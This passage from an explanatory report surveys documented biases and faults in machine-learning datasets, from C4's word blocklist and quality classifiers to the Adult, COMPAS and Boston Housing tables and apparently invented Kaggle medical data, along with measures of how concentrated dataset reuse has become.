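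Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 groups by their vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be deleted than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a sample of 50 deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", the researchers judged 22% and 36% respectively to be inoffensive or not sexual, including some that discussed same-sex marriage. Most of the sampled pages were of the kind the list was meant to catch.

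The audit found that C4's blocklist removed 42% of the pages in African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar that many, but not all, African Americans speak. It removed 32% of the pages in English associated with Hispanic speakers and 6.2% of those in English associated with white speakers. After filtering, African American English made up 0.07% of C4.

These figures depend on a program that estimates a text's dialect, trained on 60 million tweets and census data about the places they came from. For *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) had three native speakers of African American English check 1,054 texts from C4 that the program had classified as African American English. The speakers found features of the variety in 44.7% of the texts that the program rated 50% to 60% likely to be in it, but in only 23% of those it rated at least 90% likely. Many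 of the rest were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne.

The 42% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much writing by African Americans the blocklist removed. Some of the removed text was spam about rap music. But Deas and colleagues also used a second program that looks for grammatical features such as "he at home" for "he is at home", and all of these features were rarer after filtering. Removing lists of artists' names wouldn't have that effect, so the blocklist probably removed this variety of English more often, though nobody has measured the difference well.

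The texts with features of African American English that remain after filtering are also an odd sample. The native speakers thought that 51% of them were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of these didn't seem to be written by a human, and others were companies' social-media posts in imitation slang. About 12% of the texts classed as African American English in C4 overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics. A model trained on such texts might learn a caricature of African American English, and adding more of them would not help.

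Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested the same blocklist and three other filters on English sentences from a 2024 crawl. Among sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, the blocklist flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned people who are not transgender. The figures were 61.4% for women and 47.3% for men. These are not the rates at which the blocklist would remove ordinary text, because the set excludes sentences that no filter flagged.

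Much of the pattern came from the blocklist. It flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans, while a toxicity classifier trained by the makers of Dolma, another collection, flagged 8.1% of them. Because the blocklist flagged nearly all of these sentences, many may well have come from similar pages, such as adverts for pornography. A list of slurs flagged transgender people slightly less often than others.

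Two students then read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. The researchers had deliberately picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the rate for typical flagged text could be much lower.

### What a quality score measures

To filter web pages for GPT-3's training data, OpenAI trained a simple quality classifier to tell examples of good text from random pages in Common Crawl. The examples came from Wikipedia, books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. Common Crawl pages that looked more like these examples were more likely to get into the training data.

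Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this classifier and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. School newspapers are useful here because their writers are similar in age and cover similar topics, while census data show how rich, urban and educated each school's area is.

Newspapers from richer, more urban and better-educated areas got higher scores, but each effect was modest. With the other factors held constant, the average score was 1 percentage point higher where local homes were worth twice as much, or where the share of adults with a degree was 17 points higher. Newspapers from a completely rural county would score about 7 points lower than those from a completely urban one. All the factors together accounted for only 14% of the variation between schools.

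Topic affected scores much more than grammatical person did. An opinion piece about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than one about food, whereas writing in the first or second person lowered the score by about 5 points. In a separate test on 12,100 English exams by foreign students, the essay question predicted the score far better than the examiners' marks did. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored very high, and essays on whether to travel in a group scored low, perhaps because students answered that question with personal stories.

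The classifier also gave similar scores to factually reliable and unreliable news sources. So "quality" here meant roughly "resembles a newspaper or an encyclopaedia", and a false story written in a newspaper's style would pass.

Lucy and colleagues found the same thing with more filters. Filters trained on pages that Reddit or Wikipedia links to gave high scores to news sites, and those trained on Wikipedia itself favoured topics that Wikipedia covers well. This affects some occupations more than others. With a classifier based on Reddit links, 43% of game developers' pages were among the top-scoring tenth, while 31% of home inspectors' pages were in the bottom tenth. Pages linked to less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on all five classifiers and scorers they tried.

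Every filter kept a larger share of individuals' pages than of organisations' pages. The researchers had expected the opposite, since organisations can pay editors. For example, one widely used set of rules removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations' pages, which tend to be shorter and more repetitive. These filters therefore do not always favour the powerful.

Deas and colleagues ran 16 filters on web pages that the dialect program had labelled, and 13 were more likely to remove pages labelled African American English than pages labelled as the English of white Americans. Many of these labels may be wrong too. The program had given each one a probability of at least 80%, but the native speakers had confirmed less than a third of the C4 texts that met that threshold. Some filters may simply have been removing lists of artists' names.

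A cleaner comparison used transcripts of real conversations between speakers of African American English. Most filters were more likely to keep these than tweets or lyrics. But the web has few such transcripts, so the source of the text may matter more than the choice of filter. By the program's count, about 0.03% of the pages in FineWeb, a newer English collection from the company Hugging Face, are in African American English. The share is 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only the pages that a classifier labels educational.

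Quality scores are even harder to interpret outside English. Ostendorff applied several English-trained classifiers to websites in many languages. One gave the typical non-English website a score of 0.29 and the typical English one 0.0005, while another scored English websites higher. These scores are very unlikely to reflect how good the writing is.

Developers also can't count on a quality classifier to make text safe. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that such filters left most of the toxic text in place. Less is known about whose text developers remove when they delete duplicates. Lucy and colleagues did not test that step, and Dodge and colleagues examined only the blocklist in detail.

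### Websites that refuse the crawler

Since 2023 many website owners have used a file called robots.txt to ask AI companies' crawlers not to copy their sites. Crawlers can ignore the file, but Common Crawl and OpenAI respect it. If the owners of some kinds of website refuse more often than others, datasets made from later crawls will contain less from those kinds of site.

In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) collected these files from the million most visited websites in September 2025 and used Common Crawl's old copies to track changes since 2023. About 10.6% of the websites blocked OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, and 9.5% blocked Common Crawl's. Among the thousand most popular websites, a quarter blocked GPTBot.

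Among 3,668 news outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated for accuracy and political leaning, about a third blocked GPTBot, but the share varied greatly between types of outlet.

| Rating of the news outlet | Share blocking GPTBot |
|---|---|
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |
| High accuracy | 55.4% |
| Mixed accuracy | 8.4% |
| Low accuracy | 3.7% |

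These ratings are one organisation's opinions, so the researchers also used a measure based on behaviour. Earlier work had matched half a million Twitter accounts to American voter records and scored each website by the balance of Democrats and Republicans among the people who shared it. Among the 15,200 websites with a score, 18.5% of the balanced ones blocked GPTBot, compared with about 7% of those shared mostly by one side, whether left or right. The pattern was similar for Common Crawl's crawler, but it was new. In September 2022, the two groups had blocked that crawler about equally often, at 2.6% and 3.0%.

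The researchers then looked for an effect on the training data. Between the FineWeb releases for 2020 and 2025, the proportion of text from websites shared mostly by one side rose from 27.7% to 31.0%, presumably counting only websites with a score. The proportion from outlets rated as highly accurate fell from 0.46% to 0.26%.

Blocking may well have contributed to these changes, but the study doesn't show that it did, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim so. The web and the crawls also changed in other ways in those five years. A website with a one-sided audience isn't necessarily extreme. The word pairs most typical of the left-hand group included "climate" with "change", "student" with "Yale", and "grants" with "NIH", the American agency for medical research. This suggests that the group contains universities and science websites as well as partisan magazines.

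One study of FineWeb-Edu took 25,000 web addresses from each release since 2015. More than 20% of the text collected before 2024 came from sites that were blocking Common Crawl by August 2025. Even so, the share of FineWeb that scored high enough on educational quality to enter FineWeb-Edu rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards. The score comes from the same classifier that selects the text, so it could miss a loss of accurate reporting if other well-written pages had replaced it.

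Common Crawl's archive keeps old copies of pages, so developers who train on C4 or an early release of FineWeb still get pages whose owners have since refused crawling. Reusing an old dataset therefore avoids the bias that comes from leaving those pages out, but it also means training on out-of-date text and ignoring what the owners now want.

### When people write the labels

In text datasets that have labels, the annotators can introduce a bias of their own. To train programs that detect abuse, for example, researchers pay people to mark tweets as offensive or harmless. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that annotators in several widely used datasets were more likely to mark tweets in African American English as toxic. Models trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label such tweets offensive as other tweets. When new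 annotators were told a tweet's likely dialect, they marked fewer tweets in African American English as offensive.

This is label bias, because a word that is an insult from a stranger may be friendly between two people who both use it, and an annotator who doesn't know the dialect will record the wrong meaning. The researchers used the same dialect program as the C4 audit, but on tweets, which it was designed for. Their result also matters for web text, since developers use toxicity classifiers to select pretraining data.

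Labels can also contain misleading patterns unrelated to any group of people. In natural language inference, a program is given two sentences and labels the second as following from the first, contradicting it, or neither. To build SNLI, the best-known dataset for this task, researchers showed workers photo captions and asked them to write a sentence of each kind for each caption. Many workers took the same shortcuts. To contradict a caption, they wrote that nobody was there or that the person was sleeping. To write a sentence that followed from the caption, they replaced "dog" with "animal".

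Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier that saw only the second sentence of each pair, although the correct answer depends on both. The classifier was right about 67% of the time on SNLI and 53% on MultiNLI, a later and more varied dataset. Guessing would be right about a third of the time on either. A model could therefore score fairly well on SNLI without comparing the sentences. Adding workers from more countries would not necessarily remove this spurious correlation between the second sentence and the answer, because it comes from the instructions and from people's wish to finish quickly.

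After pretraining a chatbot, developers show annotators pairs of answers, have them label the better one, and train the model to produce answers like those they preferred. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that the annotators' judgments shape the values the model learns, while managers or clients often decide which values take priority. If most annotators come from one country, the model could apply that country's ideas of politeness to users everywhere.

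There is less evidence about these preference datasets than about web text, partly because companies keep most of them private. Anthropic published one, the Helpful and Harmless dataset, which many researchers have reused. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2025) audited its contents and trained models on it. They found that flaws in the data could make a model's safety behaviour differ between demographic groups. The private datasets may not have the same flaws.

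### Accents and dialects in speech data

Speech collections tend to over-represent people reading aloud in a standard accent. TIMIT's makers left out the speakers with foreign accents, as described earlier. LibriSpeech, a later and much larger benchmark, consists of about 1,000 hours of volunteers reading old books. Its list of speakers gives their sex but not their accent or dialect, so researchers can't easily tell which accents or dialects are missing or report error rates for each one.

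In *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested commercial speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. On average, the programs made 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. The Black speakers lived in the eastern United States and the white speakers in California, so region might explain some of the difference. The gap was just as large when the researchers compared identical phrases, which suggests that the programs had trouble with pronunciation rather than vocabulary or grammar. Too few recordings of Black speakers in the training data would explain this, but the companies had not published what they trained on. Their current products may do better.

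## Which biases have been found in standard tabular and medical datasets?

Banks, courts and hospitals keep much of their information about people as tabular data, with a row for each person and a column for each fact, such as age, income or blood pressure. The standard tabular datasets are tiny compared with collections of web text, and some are short enough to read in an afternoon. Yet researchers missed serious faults in them for years, or knew about the faults and kept using the datasets.

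### How a few small tables became the default

In 1987 the University of California, Irvine (UCI) started an online repository of datasets. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) explains that each dataset came with a fixed split into training and test data, so people could compare the scores of different methods.

Researchers who study fairness also need columns for race, sex or age, and an outcome that is more common in some groups than in others. Two of the first papers in the field, from 2008 and 2009, used two UCI tables that met these needs, German Credit and Adult. Later researchers used the same tables so that they could compare their methods with the earlier ones. A familiar table also reassures readers that the researchers didn't make up data to suit their method. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 558 articles on fairness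 from 2014 to mid-2021. Adult appeared in 118 of them, COMPAS (a table about criminal defendants) in 81, and German Credit in 35.

Researchers still use these datasets despite the criticism. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) tests methods for reducing bias on Adult, COMPAS and a credit dataset, and calls them well-established benchmarks. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses newer census data for its main test, but also uses Adult, COMPAS and German Credit to check that the results hold on other data.

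### Adult and the $50,000 line

Adult has 48,842 rows, each describing someone who answered a US Census Bureau survey in March 1994. The task is to predict from 14 facts, such as education and age, whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. The survey was good, with trained interviewers and a sample designed to represent the population. Fabris and colleagues object more to the task, which they call contrived because predicting incomes this way has little social use.

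Most of Adult's problems come from its $50,000 income threshold. The median income in 1994 was $26,000. About 76% of people earned less than $50,000, as did 88% of Black people and 89% of women. A model that predicted an income below $50,000 for every woman would therefore be right about 89% of the time. Ding and colleagues found that a standard model trained on Adult was right for 85% of people overall, 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women. Black people's and women's incomes were easier to guess, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that the model served them especially well.

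Ding and colleagues wanted to try other income thresholds, but Adult records only whether a person earned more than $50,000, and its documentation described the source only as the "1994 Census database". They identified the survey, searched more than 400 possible variables for ones that matched Adult's columns, and rebuilt a nearly identical table with the actual incomes. They then raised the threshold in steps from $6,000 to about $70,000 and trained a new model at each step.

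They measured fairness in two ways. Let *Y* be the true label, *Ŷ* the model's prediction and *A* the group a person belongs to, with 1 meaning "earns more than the threshold". Demographic parity requires the model to say yes equally often in both groups:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = a) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = b).

Equal opportunity requires this only among the people who really do earn more:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *A* = a) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *A* = b).

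The size of the violations varied considerably with the income threshold, as did how well three well-known methods for reducing them seemed to work. Making a model satisfy either criterion reduced accuracy much more with a threshold near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. One of the methods enforces demographic parity during training, and its models moved further from equal opportunity as the threshold rose. At the highest thresholds, too few people had the positive label for the researchers to compare the methods meaningfully on equal opportunity. A paper that tested only on Adult could therefore report that fairness requires little loss of accuracy because of the threshold two people chose in the 1990s.

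To replace Adult, Ding and colleagues released folktables, free software that builds tasks from a much larger census survey. Its five ready-made tasks involve predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, has public health insurance, has stayed at the same address for a year, has a job, or takes more than 20 minutes to get to work. The income task for 2018 has about 1.66 million rows, and users can change its threshold. The data come in separate tables for each state and each year from 2014 to 2018, so researchers can check whether a finding holds in more than one place.

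Fairness results from one state often don't hold in another. One method makes a model fairer by adjusting the score each group needs for a positive prediction. This lowered accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by close to 5% in others. A model that satisfied demographic parity on data from its training state could violate it in another. Results varied less over time than between states. When the researchers trained a model on data from 2014 and tested it on later years, its accuracy fell slightly but the fairness measure hardly changed.

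The gap between groups also persisted in the newer, larger table. In the 1994 data, the model correctly identified 58.0% of the white people who earned more than $50,000 and 46.5% of the Black people who did. In the 2018 data the figures were 66.5% and 51.7%, so the gap grew from 11.5 to 14.8 percentage points. The two years aren't quite comparable, because inflation had made $50,000 a much more ordinary income by 2018. Still, more data alone doesn't seem enough to close the gap. Nobody can predict incomes perfectly from these columns, so a model will misclassify some people however many rows it is trained on, and someone has to decide how those errors are distributed between groups.

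All of this data is still American, which Ding and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

### COMPAS and the difference between arrest and crime

COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica collected its 2013 and 2014 scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and matched them with criminal records to find out whether the program was biased against Black people. Researchers have since used ProPublica's table to train and compare their own prediction methods.

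The label in this table records whether the police arrested the person again within two years. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) argues that rearrest is a poor measure of reoffending because policing is uneven, as described earlier, and that the error differs by race.

Suppose 40 out of 100 released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods commit another crime, and the police arrest 30 of them in the first neighbourhood and 15 in the second. A model that predicted arrests perfectly would rate the first neighbourhood as twice as dangerous. It would also get a perfect test score, because the test labels record the same police's arrests. Checking for equal opportunity wouldn't expose the problem either, because it compares only people listed in the table as reoffenders, and the table leaves out 10 reoffenders in the first neighbourhood and 25 in the second.

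Some researchers have proposed using only arrests for violent crime, because they think the police pursue violent crimes more evenly. Bao and colleagues cite evidence that even the arrest rates for these crimes vary with race. Other fields have obtained a more accurate picture by asking people what crimes they have committed, but ProPublica's table contains only official records.

The columns that a model uses to make its predictions have the same fault, since many of them summarise past arrests. The table would show a 3 for any man with three past arrests, whether he was Black or white. But Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, who said that three arrests suggested something serious about a white man, while she could infer almost nothing from them about a Black man, because the police arrested Black men all the time for trivial things.

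The COMPAS data also contain a mistake. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the journalists required a two-year follow-up for people who had not been rearrested but did not apply the same cut-off to those who had, so the data included too many reoffenders. Treating both groups alike lowers the reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. By 2019, many researchers had tested methods on these data, apparently without checking how ProPublica had put them together.

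Bao and colleagues conclude that COMPAS is unsuitable as a general benchmark. Fabris and colleagues largely agree, though they credit COMPAS with drawing attention to fairness. The objections are strongest when someone claims that a method would make real courts fairer. They matter less when researchers only want to show that an algorithm runs, although almost any tabular dataset would serve that purpose.

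### Misleading columns in German Credit and Boston Housing

German Credit describes people who borrowed from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975. One column combines sex with marital status, and one of its codes covers both single men and women who were married, separated or divorced, so the table can't be used to tell which borrowers were women. The original documentation wrongly described each code as referring to only one sex.

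Ulrike Grömping published the correction in 2019, but Fabris and colleagues list several papers from 2020 and 2021 that still compared "men" with "women" on this data. The documentation also reversed the codes for foreign workers, so fewer than 5% of the bank's borrowers appeared to be German. That error doesn't change a model's accuracy, but it would mislead anyone trying to explain its decisions.

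With Boston Housing, the documentation was accurate but few people seem to have thought about what it meant. The economists David Harrison and Daniel Rubinfeld published the data in 1978 in a study of how much people would pay for cleaner air. It describes 506 small areas in and around Boston, and it became a standard exercise in predicting house prices. One of its columns is

B = 1000(Bk − 0.63)²,

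where Bk is the proportion of Black residents. Harrison and Rubinfeld expected prices to fall as this proportion rose, because of white buyers' prejudice, and to rise again where it was very high, because discrimination limited where Black people could buy. The formula builds this assumption into the data. It also hides the original figure, since an area that is 53% Black and one that is 73% Black both get a value of 10.

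Students who followed tutorials on Boston Housing were training a model to price homes partly by the race of the neighbours. Scikit-learn, a popular free machine-learning library, included the dataset for years. Its maintainers deprecated the dataset in 2021, so that loading it produced a warning, and removed it the following year, but copies remain easy to find elsewhere.

### One community's diabetes records

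The Pima Indians Diabetes Dataset contains 768 records of women from a Native American community in Arizona, where government researchers had studied diabetes for decades because it was exceptionally common. *Digital Natives* (2017), by the historian Joanna Radin, traces how the dataset became a standard test for algorithms, including many unrelated to diabetes or even to health. Radin was concerned less with accuracy than with what researchers owe to a community whose medical records they keep reusing in this way.

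The table includes no men and only one ethnic group, so tools built from it to predict diabetes in general may be inaccurate. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* cites a figure that 71% of the diabetes-prediction studies published between 2018 and 2023 trained models on it.

The same paper cites evidence that models built on such narrow groups perform worse on other patients. Performance is usually measured by the AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen person with the disease than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The AUC fell by 0.06 to 0.11, which is enough to make a useful model mediocre, but it isn't clear how much of this evidence comes from the Pima data.

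A small table can also limit which questions researchers ask. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* reviews 169 studies that applied AI to kidney disease. Sixty used the same UCI table of 400 cases, or a copy of it, and all 60 built models to detect whether a patient already has the disease rather than predict who will develop it later, which doctors would often find more useful. The studies that did predict later disease mainly used data collected from patients over time.

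### Skin, lungs and missing patients

Public collections of medical images have some of the same gaps as the face datasets described earlier. Wen, Khan and colleagues (2022) reviewed 21 open collections of skin-cancer images, containing about 107,000 images in total. Only 2,436 images had a recorded skin type. Of these, ten showed brown skin and one showed dark brown or black skin. The remaining images may include more dark skin, but their skin types were not recorded.

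Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) tested three diagnostic programs on 656 images of skin growths from Stanford clinics. They chose the images to include many patients with dark skin and used biopsy results to establish which growths were malignant. One program had been trained on HAM10000, a public collection of about 10,000 images, mostly of light skin. Its AUC was about 0.72 on the lightest skin and 0.57 on the darkest, where it was not much better than guessing. Further training on the new images closed the gap between light and dark skin, which is fairly good evidence that the original training data had caused it.

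The evidence from chest X-rays is harder to interpret. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three large public collections and found that the models wrongly classified sick patients as healthy more often when the patients were women, Black, Hispanic, or on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. But women were not rare in these collections, so a shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and if the software or the radiologists made more mistakes with some groups, the measured gaps would be partly wrong.

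Another kind of bias appeared in the lung images used to develop tools for diagnosing COVID-19. MIT Technology Review (2021) reported that a team including Derek Driggs of the University of Cambridge examined 415 published tools and found none fit for clinical use. Only 62 came with enough detail to pass two standard quality checks. According to IEEE Spectrum, 16 of those 62 studies had used images of children's lungs as their healthy examples and images of adults' lungs as their COVID cases, without mentioning it in their methods. A model could do well on such data by telling children from adults, and adding more images from the same two sources would not remove this spurious correlation.

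### The stroke and diabetes tables on Kaggle

Researchers could find the faults in Adult and COMPAS because they could trace the records to a survey and a county, respectively. This has proved impossible for two popular medical tables on Kaggle, a Google-owned website where anyone can upload a dataset. Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) investigated both tables, one on stroke and one on diabetes, in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*.

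They used TRIPOD+AI, an international checklist of what researchers should report when they build a model to predict a patient's diagnosis or future health. Nine of its items concern provenance, such as where, when, why and how the data was collected and which patients it covers. Both tables scored 0 out of 9, according to QUT (2026), the Australian university where Gibson works.

The contents were also suspicious, as Khusainov (2026) details in *В популярных медицинских наборах данных нашли признаки ненадёжности*, a Russian account of the study. The stroke table has 5,110 rows. Ages stop abruptly at 82, and the pattern of blood-sugar values changes suddenly after a certain patient number. Only 0.3% of the values are missing, nearly all of them in one column, whereas real hospital records usually have many missing values. The diabetes table has exactly 100,000 rows, of which 6,939 are exact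 duplicates. Almost 30,000 of the supposed patients have a body mass index between 27 and 28, and the blood-sugar measurements repeat a very small set of values.

The tables also lack basic medical information. The stroke table doesn't distinguish strokes caused by a blocked vessel from those caused by bleeding, and the diabetes table doesn't separate type 1 from type 2.

Gibson and colleagues suspect that somebody simulated, altered or invented the data, but they can't prove it. The stroke table's uploader had warned that its source was confidential and that people should use it only for education. According to its description, the diabetes table came from the electronic records of several healthcare providers, whom the uploader declined to name.

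Unknown provenance is a different fault from bias, because measuring a bias requires something to compare the dataset with. We can say that Pima has no men and that Adult's threshold is too high for most women because we know whom the rows describe. If the stroke table came from a clinic in Bangladesh, researchers could compare it with other patients there, but if a program generated it, there are no patients to compare. A generated table might resemble some population by luck, but nobody could find out, and a doctor would have no reason to trust a model trained on it.

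### How far the two tables spread

Gibson and colleagues found 125 peer-reviewed studies that had built prediction models from these tables, about 100 of them using the stroke table. According to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*, the studies came from 32 countries, and 67% of the stroke papers and 80% of the diabetes papers made practical recommendations. Researchers had turned 11 models into tools for computers or phones, and two of these, both stroke-risk calculators, were still online when Gibson's study came out.

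There is evidence that three other models were used in clinical practice, though it may consist only of statements in the papers. Retraction Watch's *'Comically bad' datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* describes one article that said a hospital in Indonesia would use its model, another that claimed a successful stroke diagnosis, and a third whose researchers said they were introducing their model at a local heart clinic. Nobody has documented harm to a patient. A medical-device patent registered to two Californian universities cites one of the models.

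Some papers describe origins for the stroke table that its uploader never supplied, and their accounts can't all be true. Two mention clinics in Bangladesh, one mentions clinical volunteers, and one mentions health records from the consultancy McKinsey.

The models also appear in 86 review articles. Adrian Barnett, one of the researchers, told Retraction Watch that this has a laundering effect, because few people who read a review go back to check the original data. For example, the systematic review *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction* included ten articles that had used data from Kaggle, and it lists Kaggle as a source alongside hospital records and disease registries. When Gibson and Barnett questioned one paper online, an author defended it by listing 25 other articles that had used the same dataset.

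In a similar case, a Kaggle photo collection used in a paper on detecting strokes from faces includes a picture of Sylvester Stallone as Rambo. In November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* reported on more than a dozen papers that used fingerprint images which seem never to have come with blood type information. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* is more careful. It states that its 1,000 records may or may not describe real patients, and uses them only to compare methods.

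### Retractions and Kaggle's response

By May 2026, *Scientific Reports* had retracted three papers that used the stroke or diabetes table because their authors couldn't say where the data came from or whether it was accurate. Three more of the journal's papers were under investigation. By July there had been seven retractions, according to QUT. Gibson and colleagues want Kaggle to remove both tables, and want journals and repositories to require provenance information.

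Kaggle told Retraction Watch that it relies on its users to report where data comes from, and that the two tables don't break its rules. It called synthetic data entirely legitimate for developing and comparing methods, but said such datasets were not meant as primary evidence for medical research or decisions. This is a reasonable defence of hosting the stroke table, whose uploader had said much the same. It is weaker for the diabetes table, because a user who believed its description would have thought the patients were real. When Gibson reported his concerns to Kaggle, a representative said the company was working on better ways to highlight synthetic data, and that it was unclear what response he wanted.

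## How much does machine-learning research reuse a few datasets?

The Adult dataset appeared in about a fifth of the fairness papers that Fabris and colleagues surveyed, and about 100 papers built models from the same dubious stroke table. Both fields are small and may be unusual. Koch and colleagues studied machine learning as a whole, using a catalogue of tens of thousands of papers and the datasets they used.

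### The Papers With Code catalogue

The catalogue came from Papers With Code, a website that researchers at Facebook created to list machine-learning papers with their datasets and results. Anyone could add a task or a result, and the site's software searched new papers for the names of known datasets. When Koch and colleagues downloaded the catalogue in June 2021, it linked 4,384 datasets to 60,647 papers.

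Most of these datasets, about 3,760, had fewer than five recorded uses, while eight had more than 500. The eight include ImageNet and COCO, which contain few photographs from Africa, and Cityscapes, which contains German street scenes. The others are CelebA (celebrity faces), KITTI (recordings from a car), MNIST (handwritten digits), SQuAD (reading-comprehension questions) and the Penn Treebank (sentences with their grammar marked).

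A paper can name a dataset without using it, so the researchers counted a use only if the paper and the dataset shared a task label. Some of the most popular datasets had no original task on record, and the researchers looked up 90 of these by hand. They left out another 550, which accounted for 10.2% of the uses. To compare tasks, they kept the 133 largest broad tasks, such as image generation, and treated the people working on each one as a community.

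The catalogue contained only 58.9% of the papers from leading conferences between 2015 and 2020, though these had received 89.3% of the citations. Coverage was much lower for 2015 (38.9%) than for 2020 (68.8%), which is a reason for some caution about trends over those years.

### Measuring concentration

Koch and colleagues measured how unevenly each community used its datasets with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. It is 0 if a community uses all its datasets equally often, and it approaches 1 as a single dataset takes all the uses. If a community has *n* datasets, *xᵢ* is the number of uses of dataset *i*, and *x̄* is the average number of uses, then

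*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*| ÷ (2*n*²*x̄*).

Suppose a community uses four datasets 70, 20, 5 and 5 times. The differences between the six pairs are 50, 65, 65, 15, 15 and 0, which add up to 210. The formula counts every pair twice, so the numerator is 420. The average is 25 uses, so the denominator is 2 × 4² × 25 = 800, and *G* is 420 / 800 = 0.525.

With only four datasets, *G* can't exceed 0.75, however unevenly they are used. Koch and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying *G* by *n*/(*n* − 1). Here that factor is 4/3, and the corrected value is 0.70.

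By 2020 the median community had a corrected Gini of 0.60. Koch and colleagues cite World Bank income Ginis of 0.41 for the United States and 0.63 for South Africa. In a statistical model that held each community's size and age constant, the Gini rose by an estimated 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. The rise was smaller for language tasks, and in some versions of the model its direction changed.

The Gini can rise when new, rarely used datasets appear, so the increase doesn't necessarily show the concentration on "fewer and fewer datasets" that Koch and colleagues describe. If a community uses two datasets 50 times each, its Gini is 0. Adding three new datasets with one use each raises the corrected Gini to 0.71, although the two old datasets' share of all uses falls from 100% to 97%. Researchers were publishing many new datasets in these years, and the model did not control for their number.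 The study found the same trend with a measure based on entropy, but new, rarely used datasets affect that measure in the same way.

So the established datasets may not have increased their share of use. The safer conclusion is that use was very uneven and that most new datasets did little to change this.

### Borrowing from other tasks

A community can concentrate on a few datasets that it made for its own purposes. To see how often researchers borrow instead, Koch and colleagues compared the task a dataset was made for with the task of each paper that used it. For each community they calculated

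adoption = papers using other tasks' datasets ÷ (papers using other tasks' datasets + papers using the task's own datasets),

creation = datasets made for the task ÷ (datasets made for the task + datasets imported from other tasks).

The table shows the medians. "Methods" covers tasks such as transfer learning, where researchers study a technique that applies to many kinds of data.

| Communities | Adoption | Creation |
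|---|---|---|
| All | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| Methods | 74.1% | 52.6% |
| Language | 27.4% | 76.0% |

Both numbers in the first row can be above half because adoption is a share of papers and creation is a share of datasets. If a community made six datasets and imported four, then wrote 40 papers with its own and 60 with the imported ones, both numbers would be 60%. Researchers in most communities had datasets made for their task, but used them less than imported ones.

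Koch and colleagues aren't sure why natural-language processing differs. Text may be easier to collect and label, or its research communities may be large enough to sustain their own datasets.

Image generation is an extreme case, with only 7.49% of its papers testing models on datasets made for that task. Among the most popular datasets in these papers, only FFHQ, a collection of faces, was made for generating images. Face-recognition papers used a narrow range of datasets. The eight leading ones included IJB-A, which has few darker-skinned women, and MS-Celeb, which has been withdrawn.

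The adoption figures depend on how finely one divides the field. When the researchers included all 269 broad tasks rather than the largest 133, median adoption rose to 69.7%. With 1,025 tasks, many of them tiny, it was 100%. If someone uses a pedestrian-detection dataset to find cyclists, the dataset counts as borrowed if the site lists these as separate tasks, but not if it lists both under "object detection". The 57.8% figure is a reasonable summary for large, broad communities, but not for narrower ones. There were too few data to tell whether adoption was becoming more common.

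### New labels or none

Researchers who adopt a dataset for a new task either relabel its examples or use it unchanged, and the catalogue does not separate the two. *LAND* (Cohen and Marcireau, 2026) describes a case of relabelling in neuromorphic engineering, a field that builds sensors and computers modelled on the nervous system. One team took a collection of recordings called DSEC and added labels for following several moving objects at once.

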